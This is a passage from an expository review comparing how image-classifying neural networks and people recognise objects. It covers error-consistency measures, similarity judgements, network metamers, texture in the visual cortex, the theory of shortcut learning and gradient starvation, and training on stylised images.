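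One study compared people with 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet, using kappa to measure agreement beyond chance. On the original cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, scored 0.080. The CNNs agreed with one another far more. On edge drawings, kappa reached 0.793 between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, despite their very different depths (121 and 18 layers).

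The study also tested CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and was modelled on the primate visual system. It did very well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how closely they match primate brains and behaviour. But on the conflict images its kappa was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

### Unequal accuracy and small samples

Kappa can't be high when one observer is much more accurate than the other. Suppose one is right on 95% of pictures and the other on 60%. Even if the second observer also gets wrong every picture that the first does, they agree on only 65% of pictures, compared with 59% by chance, so kappa can't exceed about 0.15. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is zero however many the other makes.

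On the conflict images, the shape category counts as the right answer. People usually choose it and CNNs usually don't, so kappa would be low even if the CNNs' few successes came on exactly the pictures that people find easiest. The low score therefore partly reflects the difference in shape bias that had already been measured. Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison because people named 75% correctly and the CNNs 54% on average, so kappa could reach about 0.56. On silhouettes, CNNs with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors.

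Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimated the noise by repeatedly drawing random samples of pictures from an experiment's results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa each time. In simulations with 400 pictures, 95% of the values fell within a range about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, so that there are enough errors to compare.

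### Seventeen kinds of altered picture

The largest comparison of this kind dates from 2021. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and photographs with noise or low contrast. The people completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory. These are the results for five of the models:

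| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |

By 2021, the best models were at least as accurate as people on most of these sets, although people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time. The models' errors still differed from people's. Noisy Student, a CNN that learned partly from labels assigned by another network, was the most accurate of all 52 models, but its errors matched people's about as poorly as AlexNet's did.

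The limit on kappa may explain part of this. Klein and colleagues point out that a model can score as less human-like because it is more accurate than people. Results on the 17 sets fit this explanation. On five of them, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, people were still more accurate than the best models, and more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12, where the best models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

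Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that they still supported the main conclusion that people's errors resembled other people's errors more than any model's. The data did not support most of the ranking of models, because each model's range of plausible scores overlapped with its neighbours'. They found the same problem in the part of Brain-Score that uses these data. CLIP came first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

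The 2021 study also suggests why models agree so well with one another. If a training set contains a shortcut, any network flexible enough to learn it may do so, whatever its architecture. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.68 with VGG-16, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same photographs. Its kappa was only 0.10 with another ResNet-50, trained on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had scrambled the textures. On silhouettes, the two values were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67. Training data therefore seem to influence errors more than architecture does, though not equally for every kind of picture.

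### Pictures graded by human difficulty

The 17 sets contain different amounts of blur, noise and contrast, and these amounts have no common unit. A mild-looking blur may be harder for people than a severe-looking loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regraded 14 of the sets by how much each alteration lowered people's accuracy:

shift = (average score on altered pictures − average score on unaltered pictures) / spread of scores on unaltered pictures

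Here a score is log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which stretches the scale near 100%. A fall from 98% to 96% lowers the score about as much as a fall from 50% to 33%.

Xu and colleagues used a statistical procedure to sort the alterations into four groups: about as easy as unaltered pictures, moderately harder, much harder, and so hard that people were guessing. They left the last group out of the comparison because people who are guessing don't agree in any meaningful way. In the two middle groups, they compared 31 models with people by error consistency and by a second measure of whether two observers who both get a picture wrong give the same wrong answer. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another.

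No model came close to the human level overall. Vision-language models (versions of CLIP and the similar BLIP) were the most consistently human-like. CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers on moderately harder pictures, but on much harder ones the CNNs' agreement with people fell sharply and the transformers' errors were more human-like. Earlier work averaged over all levels of difficulty, which would have hidden this reversal.

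On moderately harder pictures, several models' wrong answers nearly matched people's, so some pictures evidently mislead both. The comparison between model families is harder to interpret because the vision-language models were trained on text and on far more pictures than the others, so their advantage may not come from their architecture. The study also tested only four people on each alteration.

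### Picking the odd one out

People rarely make errors on clear photographs, but they can still judge how similar the objects are. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million such choices from 5,301 online workers, using pictures of 1,854 kinds of object from the THINGS collection. Some choices are obvious, such as picking the candelabra when the other two pictures show a cat and a dog. People disagree about others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of this disagreement, even the best possible predictor could match only about 67% of choices, while random guessing would match 33%.

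Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, gave the odd-one-out task to a wide range of networks. A network internally represents each picture as a long list of numbers. The researchers paired the two pictures with the most similar lists and counted the third as the odd one out. A network's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted how often its choices matched people's (the correlation was 0.099). Its training data and loss function made a noticeable difference, but its size and architecture did not.

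A network's similarity judgements can differ from people's because its representation lacks the information people use, or because it contains that information but gives it little weight. Suppose a network represents each picture with two numbers, one for stripes and one for being an animal. A zebra is (3, 1), a horse is (0, 1) and a striped shirt is (3, 0). The zebra and the shirt are closest, so the horse is the odd one out. Dividing the first number by 3 and multiplying the second by 5 gives (1, 5), (0, 5) and (1, 0). Now the zebra and the horse are closest, although no information has been added.

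Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a rescaling of this kind, which could also mix the numbers together, to some of the human choices and tested it on objects not used in the fitting. The best models then matched 60 to 61.5% of choices. The same rescaling improved the match with two other sets of judgements, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. Much of the mismatch therefore came from how the numbers were weighted. A model built directly from the human choices reached 64%, which suggests that the networks' descriptions still lacked something. They captured animals and food well, but did poorly on sports equipment and on royal objects such as crowns and thrones, which have little visibly in common.

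A rescaling fitted only to these choices may discard distinctions that other tasks need. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) addresses this problem. Later work changed the networks themselves. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) observed that people organise objects in a hierarchy, from fine distinctions between breeds of dog to broad ones between living and non-living things. They also observed that models do not capture every level. They trained one model to imitate human judgements, then used it to train others. These models agreed better with people, including on new judgements collected at several levels of the hierarchy.

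However, a model that is more human-like by one measure can be less so by another. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared several measures of agreement with people across models. Performance on learning tasks built from the THINGS judgements correlated only moderately with performance on the odd-one-out task itself (0.54), and correlated negatively with agreement about which parts of a picture matter for recognising it (−0.48).

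### The same choice for different reasons

The percentage of matching choices doesn't show what the choices depend on. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, analysed 4.7 million human choices and 20 million choices derived from VGG-16. For each side, they looked for a short list of dimensions that could reproduce the choices. Every object gets a value of zero or more on each dimension, and two objects are similar if they have high values on the same ones:

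similarity(i, j) = Σ value of i on dimension d · value of j on dimension d, summed over all dimensions d

People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70. Two raters looked at the pictures with the highest values on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or the network. They classed most of the human dimensions as semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is or is for, such as food. Far more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as round, green or stringy, or a mixture of visual and semantic. Some visual dimensions were simple shapes, such as boxes and tubes, so the contrast between people and the network is not between shape and texture. CLIP also leaned towards visual dimensions, but less strongly.

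Dimensions that looked alike sometimes covered different things. People and VGG-16 both had a dimension for animals, but some animals scored very low on the network's version, while cages and wire mesh scored high. The cow-and-meadow problem also appears in the network's internal representations. Across all pairs of objects, the correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55.

Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out, but people relied on a semantic dimension and the network on a visual one.

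This doesn't show that people recognise objects by meaning, because someone who compares a lemon with a banana has already recognised both and can draw on what they know about fruit. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage of human recognition may be as visual as the network's. Comparing people with the network at that stage requires a different kind of evidence.

### Pictures that only a network confuses

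Two stimuli that differ physically but look the same are called metamers. The standard example is a pair of lights that mix different wavelengths but appear to be the same yellow. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for neural networks. They started with noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of the network responded as it did to a natural photograph:

difference = Σ (response of unit k to the new picture − response of unit k to the photograph)², summed over all units k in the layer

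Once this difference is close to zero, every later layer responds to both pictures in nearly the same way, so the network gives them the same label. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should see the same kind of object in both pictures. They often did when the pictures were matched at an early layer, but when the match was at a late layer, they usually could not recognise the new picture at all.

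Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too. Each network is therefore insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks, so a shared reliance on texture can't fully explain the mismatch with people. People more easily recognised metamers from networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their input.

*MAME*, published in 2026, used people's responses to guide the changes to a picture. People and networks agreed better on high-level features than on low-level ones. One possible reason is that the filters in the first layer of ResNet-50 are only 7 pixels wide and miss coarse, gradual variation. The better agreement on high-level features does not contradict the earlier result, because people may notice the high-level changes that a network responds to and also notice others that do not affect it.

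### Texture in the visual cortex

Researchers compare networks with brains mainly by prediction. They show people or monkeys a set of pictures, record the brain's responses, and fit weights to a network's features:

predicted response = Σ weight k · feature k, summed over all features k

Researchers can compare a network with the brain by fitting weights that predict brain responses from the network's features, then testing the predictions on new pictures. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that many kinds of architecture predicted responses equally well in this area, which is important for recognising objects. Because the weights are fitted after the network is trained, a good prediction shows that the network's features contain the relevant information, but not that the network uses it as the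 brain does.

The information that CNNs and the visual cortex share may be largely texture. In 2022 Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner showed people a photograph of an object among synthetic pictures that had the same complex features in a scrambled arrangement. People easily found the real object. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues' summary of the study, neither CNNs nor responses in the visual cortex distinguished natural pictures from scrambled ones, though both could pick out an object of a different category. This agrees with the macaque recordings in *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*.

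*Shared texture-like representations, not global form* (2026) applies the same idea to networks' success at predicting brain responses. Networks that recognise objects better do not reliably predict brain responses better, which would make sense if the predictions depend mostly on texture-like features that even weaker networks have. If so, this success is weaker evidence than many researchers had thought that brains and networks recognise objects by similar computations.

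However, networks and people may not describe texture in the same way. Gatys and colleagues had described texture with a table of which filters in a network respond together. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) measured how well this description captured what people perceive for many CNNs, and found no connection with the networks' Brain-Scores.

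Vision transformers may be closer than CNNs to people in how they process textures. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), three vision transformers were better than a CNN at predicting how well people recognise textures. The transformers' representations of the textures also resembled one another but not the CNN's. The comparison included only one CNN, so the difference could be specific to that network.

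### Encoding and readout

The macaque recordings had already suggested that people's preference for shape arises after the visual cortex has formed a texture-like description. Jagadeesh and Gardner found some support for this when they weighted the cortical responses separately for each image. The weighted responses favoured the natural arrangement of features more strongly, so the cortical responses did contain information about arrangement, although it did not dominate.

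Some networks had encoded more about shape and category than their answers showed. Rescaling brought networks' similarity judgements much closer to people's, and when Cutler and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer, it named over 95% of shaded shapes. The anagram experiments are less decisive. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same tiles stayed more alike than pictures of the same animal. This shows that information about the tiles dominated, but information about the animal may still have been present.

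Metamers are the strongest evidence for a difference in encoding. When a layer responds identically to two pictures, no later stage can tell them apart, however it weights the responses. But metamers look unlike anything a camera would produce, so a network may fail to distinguish a picture of a dog from its metamer and still make every distinction it needs for photographs. The poor results for royal and sporting objects suggest a gap that also affects ordinary pictures, but they rule out only a simple rescaling, and a more complex readout might recover more. On present evidence, differences in weighting explain much, but not all, of the disagreement over ordinary photographs.

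### Do representations converge?

There is also evidence that networks are becoming more alike and more like people. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks trained for different goals, and even on different media such as pictures and text, converge on a shared statistical model of the world. It extends the idea to brains, arguing that brains and networks face similar tasks and learn from similar data. It also cites evidence that networks' measures of how similar two pictures are agree with people's judgements, even when the networks were not trained for this.

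*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) tested part of this idea by examining more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied architectures and training goals. Some recurred across networks, including ones that reflect meaning as well as simple image statistics. The most widely shared dimensions also best matched human brain scans. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) draws a parallel with people, whose brains respond similarly to the same images despite differences in anatomy and experience.

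These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks and people see in entirely different ways. But networks can converge with one another without converging with people. The CNNs of 2020 agreed closely with one another about which pictures were difficult but barely agreed with people, perhaps because the networks had learned the same shortcuts from the same photographs. Broad measures of similarity also give most weight to large divisions, such as animals versus vehicles. Two observers can agree on these divisions while using different cues, and still disagree about an image of a cat with an elephant's skin.

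The odd-one-out task tests more directly whether training on more data makes models represent images more as people do. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, the models trained on images and text had learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion pictures. After rescaling, they all matched people's choices about equally often, and all remained at least about six percentage points below the ceiling.

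## Why training favours some cues over others

The CNNs that had difficulty with nearly the same pictures had different architectures and random starting weights. The loss formula does not favour texture over outline, yet the networks came to rely on similar cues. This is partly because of how training changes the weights. Once a network has learned one cue that works, learning a second can reduce the loss only a little further.

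### An easy cue and a hard one

Take the cows in the meadow again, and give a classifier just two inputs, one for grass and one for the cow's body. In every training photograph both cues point to the right answer. Grass fills much of the picture and looks the same everywhere, while bodies vary, so let the grass input have size 3 and the body input size 1. Both are positive for cow photographs and negative for the rest. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The margin is this sum counted in favour of the right answer:

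margin = 3 · grass weight + 1 · body weight

With only two categories, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

Each training step raises a weight in proportion to the size of its input and to a quantity that can be called the pull:

pull = 1 / (1 + e^margin)

The pull is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong answer. Both weights start at zero, so the pull starts at 0.5. The grass weight grows three times as fast as the body weight, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the margin, so grass always supplies nine tenths of the margin. When the margin reaches 5, grass contributes 4.5 and the body 0.5, and the pull has dropped to 0.0067, about 1/75 of its starting value.

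Without the grass, the same amount of training would have brought the body's contribution to about 2.6. The classifier learns the grass cue faster, and this also removes most of the training signal for learning the body. For a cow on a beach, the grass input is negative, so the score is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4 and the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 1.8%.

Exceptions change this. Suppose that grass points to the wrong class in 50 of 1,000 photographs, and that it already contributes 3 to the margin while the body contributes nothing. The pull is 0.047 on each of the 950 ordinary photographs and 0.953 on each exception. The total pull on the body weight is 950 · 0.047 + 50 · 0.953, or about 93, compared with 500 at the start, so the body cue can still grow, but slowly. Just over half of that pull comes from the 50 exceptions. The grass weight has almost stopped changing, because the two groups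 pull it in opposite directions with nearly equal force.

### Gradient starvation

The gradient is the set of changes to the weights that would lower the loss fastest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger would make the fully trained network respond less to the second.

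They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof covers networks that sort examples into two categories and are trained with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. It assumes the network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training, which makes its output nearly a linear function of them (the neural tangent kernel regime). A "feature" in the proof is a mathematical direction in the network's responses to the training set, and it doesn't have to correspond to something like fur or an outline.

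If fading pull is the problem, keeping the network from becoming too confident should help. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large output scores and tested it on photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time in its worst group. With the penalty, the worst group rose to 83.2% and overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. (This version of the penalty had four settings that the researchers tuned for the task.)

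Their other main test used handwritten digits in two colours. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. The network trained with the penalty had still learned the colour cue, but it had also learned the digits' shapes, and its answers usually followed shape. The result is limited evidence about easy cues because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Shape could therefore predict at most 75% of the labels, so a network that preferred colour was using the more accurate cue in its training data. The researchers also used the test pictures to choose the strength of the penalty.

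Starvation can help when the strongest features also work on new pictures, because ignoring the weaker ones can keep a network from memorising accidents of the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A learner can get every answer right by following the arrows. They argue that learning the arrows does harm only if the learner never learns chess, although every page contains the information needed to do so.

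### What makes a cue simple

The calculation with the cows assumed that grass was the easier cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines "easy" in a way that does not depend on what networks learn. A cue is easier if the boundary between the categories needs fewer straight pieces. If one category has only negative values of a cue and the other only positive values, one straight piece is enough to separate them. If the categories alternate in five bands, it takes four.

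Their proof uses data with one cue that separates the classes with a single cut, one that needs two cuts, and many inputs of pure noise. Either cue alone predicts the label perfectly. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, and it starts from small random weights. It is trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for any example whose margin is large enough. After a few steps, the network makes almost no errors on new data. Its weights on the single-cut cue are then larger than those on the two-cut cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the weights on the two-cut cue have barely changed.

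Shah and colleagues went beyond their proof with experiments on pictures that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard CNNs, including ResNet-50, learned to classify these perfectly from the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random did not change the networks' answers, even though one of the networks, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

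Networks preferred the simple cue even when it was less accurate. In an artificial dataset, a cue that separated the classes with one cut allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of many cues that needed six cuts allowed 100%. Small networks reached about 95% and ignored all the better cues. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the same networks reached 100%. Simplicity bias had therefore reduced their accuracy even on new data from the same source, where shortcuts are expected to work.

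Shah and colleagues only conjecture that spurious cues in real photographs are simple in this sense. Nobody has counted the cuts needed to separate cows from other animals by outline. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such experiments relied on partly artificial data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They give a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

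### A shortcut beside a cue that needs two inputs

Some cues exist only in a combination of parts. A single tile of an object anagram, for example, isn't enough to distinguish a wolf from an elephant. The simplest mathematical case is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input alone predicts it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies how a network learns this rule when a shortcut is also present.

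Each example in their setting is a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a fresh random batch of examples. Unlike the work on gradient starvation, the analysis does not restrict how the weights change.

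At first the XOR cue and the shortcut both grow exponentially, at similar rates. Both also get a constant extra push from the start, but the push for XOR is smaller by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, or about ten for the 100 inputs in the paper's simulations, so the shortcut soon determines nearly every answer.

The shortcut then begins to suppress the XOR cue. It gives the right answer on most examples, so their margins grow, which multiplies the growth of the XOR cue by about e^(−margin), or 0.05 at a margin of 3. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR alone, it is almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't.

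The theorem requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. If they stay at a fixed share, the shortcut stops growing once the exceptions balance the other examples, just as the grass weight did. In simulations with enough exceptions, some units then learned XOR. The shortcut did not disappear, and different units ended up carrying the two cues. For an idealised network with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how fast the XOR cue grows at this stage:

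growth rate = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 if 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 if 1% are, and 0.014 if 0.1% are. So a network may be able to learn the harder cue from a dataset with few exceptions, but only with far longer training than anyone gives it.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also found that networks learned the colour of coloured digits first and relied on the digits themselves only later. Their theory predicts that SGD with small random batches favours the true cue, while computing each step from the full training set favours the shortcut. In their experiments, smaller batches did reduce reliance on colour. This doesn't contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, because the assumptions differ. The theorem assumes very large batches and hardly any exceptions, while Li and colleagues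 assume that the network has already formed separate parts for the two cues.

### How predictive a cue is and how available

A network might prefer a cue because it predicts the right label more often, or because it is easier to extract from the picture. Researchers call these properties predictivity and availability. The two are hard to separate in ordinary photographs, so the clearest evidence comes from artificial pictures in which several cues are equally predictive.

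In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) adapted a card-sorting test that psychologists use on people. In their training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of them was enough to identify the category. In the test pictures, they no longer changed together. With three categories, a network that sorts purely by colour scores 100% if the researchers count colour as the right answer and 33.3% if they count any other cue.

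A vision transformer and a plain fully connected network behaved almost exactly this way. ResNet-20 also strongly preferred colour but picked up some of the other cues. When colour was no longer useful, size became the preferred cue. On photographs of faces, all three networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age, a preference the researchers attribute to skin colour. This agreement between very different designs is further evidence against Kayyam's architectural explanation.

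Scimeca and colleagues argue that far more settings of a network's weights produce a rule with a short description than one with a long description, so training is more likely to arrive at the shorter rule. They found that networks' preferences among cues correlated with estimates of description length, though the true minimum length can't be computed in general.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that they could predict before training which of two cues a network would favour. They drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and fitted a simple linear readout to the upper layers of an untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50. Colour was the easiest to read out, then shape, then texture. After training on pictures in which two cues predicted the label equally well, the networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture.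 The less favoured cue was sometimes harder to read out than before training.

The CNNs in this experiment favoured shape over texture, whereas networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture when tested on the original conflict images. CNNs therefore do not always favour the same cue. The textures in this experiment were fine patterns on a single object, and the labels did not require anything like telling dog breeds apart.

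Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would prefer an easy cue to a more reliable hard one. The inputs were lists of ones and zeros, with an easy cue that a single layer could extract and a hard one based on XOR. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, but the network preferred the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied predictivity and availability independently. They made a cue more available by multiplying its size in the input, and compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data:

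shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

A sensible learner should make some use of any cue that carries information. But when a shortcut was sufficiently larger than the true cue, networks relied on it too much, even though it was less predictive. Networks with more layers relied on it even more.

Linear networks showed little of this bias, whereas the purely linear classifier in the cow calculation favoured the larger input. The results differ because both cues in the cow calculation were perfect, so many combinations of weights drive the loss towards zero. When both cues are sometimes wrong, the loss has a single lowest point, and a linear classifier can reach it however large the inputs are.

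Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of the contrast for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In a linear network, neither cue gains from being more available. In a ReLU network, the answers are more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product:

availability · μ

Here μ measures predictivity and is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. A shortcut at 85% with four times the availability therefore outweighs a true cue at 90% (4.1 to 1.28). The proof uses several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity analysed. The proof gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

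In images, a cue can be more available because it covers a larger area. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and the network favoured the larger object even when its colour was less reliable. They then tested ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in the wrong setting. This fits Tartaglini and colleagues' results with textured backgrounds.

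A cue's availability is not always independent of how reliably it predicts the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a measure of availability rose when the shortcut predicted the label more reliably. The measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

### Where in the network shortcuts form

A network could rely on a shortcut because its early layers never extract the true cue, or because its last layer ignores it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separated these possibilities by training some layers on pictures with a shortcut and the others on the same pictures without it. They tested a vision transformer and three CNNs, most thoroughly with networks pretrained on ImageNet.

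In one dataset, each photograph had a small handwritten digit blended into its corner, and the digit almost always matched the category. ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% of clean test pictures after training on clean pictures and 25.3% after training on pictures with the digits. The other datasets had misleading backgrounds or a link between gender and hair colour.

No single group of layers accounted for the whole effect. The layers before the last one made the shortcut easy to use, with corner digits entering earlier in the network than gender did. But training only the last layer on clean pictures removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors. The earlier layers therefore still held most of the information about the true cue, and the last layer had given it too little weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this "forgetting", though "neglect" might better describe what happened in the last layer.

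Their result agrees with Cutler and colleagues' retraining experiment, but it seems at odds with starvation, in which a network hardly learns the second cue at all. This is probably because these networks had learned useful object features from ImageNet before they were trained on data containing the shortcut. Hermann and Lampinen's networks started from random weights and often represented the cue they didn't rely on poorly.

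### Predictive patterns that people don't see

A person can notice and name most of the cues discussed so far, but models can also use patterns that people miss, like the fine detail in the factory photographs. Tiny, deliberate changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes contain real evidence about the category, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions.

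To test this, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They altered each picture slightly until a trained network gave it a chosen target label, then stored the picture under that label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these pictures, and it did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Since the visible dog could not have taught it what cats look like, it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alteration had added.

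The set had two versions. In the first, the targets were random, so the visible object did not predict the label. The second used a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A network that learned from visible shapes in that set would then call real dogs cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that the new network could learn the faint patterns even though the visible shapes also predicted the labels in this second version.

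Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, which predict the category well in ordinary photographs but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. The team also removed these patterns from the training pictures. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The same patterns would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned them from similar photographs.

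Audits that rely on people to spot a suspicious cue would miss these patterns. Unlike typical shortcuts, the patterns keep working on new photographs of all kinds and fail mainly when someone deliberately alters the patterns themselves. Using them lowers the training loss just as using a cow's outline does.

The training experiment's main finding stands because it needs only some adversarial examples to exploit predictive patterns, but one objection is that the conclusion is too general. Preetum Nakkiran raised it in a 2019 reply, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too". *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* likewise distinguishes examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and contain no information about the category.

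Another reply is that the patterns may not be invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed how a computer had labelled each one. They did better than chance for most of the images. People can evidently pick up some of what the network responds to, at least in images made by certain methods. But guessing a machine's answer is different from seeing the object that way.

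### From small networks to large ones

The proofs apply to networks that have one hidden layer or are so wide that their weights hardly change, and to data with two predefined cues. A theory in which the weights hardly change can't describe how a network builds a detector for wheels out of detectors for edges. LaBonte and Muthukumar drop this assumption about the weights, but their network still has only two layers of weights.

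In experiments, larger networks, including ResNets and vision transformers, also favour cues that are simple or take up a lot of the picture, and neglect rarer combinations. However, the effect is not always as large. Shah and colleagues' CNNs ignored the vehicles completely, whereas misleading backgrounds only modestly reduced the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-trained networks. Real photographs contain many exceptions, and no single simple cue can separate ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

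It is unclear whether depth increases or reduces shortcut bias. Hermann and colleagues found more shortcut bias in deeper networks, but in Seijdel and colleagues' experiment the deepest ResNets depended least on the scene. The results may differ because both cues in Hermann and colleagues' depth experiment were easy to extract with a single layer, so more layers could not make the true cue more available. In a photograph, extra layers may make the object more available.

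None of this work derives an ImageNet-trained network's texture preference from the photographs themselves. That would require measuring how predictive and how available cues such as fur, outlines and local contours are across a million pictures, and there is still no agreed way to do this.

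## Training changes meant to produce human-like cue use

If networks favour texture because it is predictive and easy to extract, then training them on pictures where it is neither should make them rely on it less. Researchers have tested this by repainting, cropping, blurring and otherwise altering the training pictures. Most judged the result by shape bias on the original conflict images. That score can rise without any improvement in recognising shape, so results on other kinds of test matter more.

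### Photographs in the style of paintings

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which surface texture hardly predicts the label. Each photograph keeps its layout but takes on the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. One photograph of a lemur might get thick brushstrokes and another might get flat blocks of colour.

The method behind the conflict images adjusts pixels little by little, which would have taken far too long for more than a million photographs. The team used a faster method that rescales the responses F of a CNN's filters to the photograph:

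new F = s(painting) · (F − m(photograph)) / s(photograph) + m(painting)

Here m is a filter's average response across the picture and s is the spread of its responses. A filter that responded most strongly at the lemur's ears still does, which preserves the layout, but its average and spread now match the painting's. A second network turns the new responses back into a picture. The conflict images were made with a different method, so a network could not do well on them just by learning this method's quirks.

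Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, compared with 95.9% for people. But its first answer was correct for 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, down from 76.1%.

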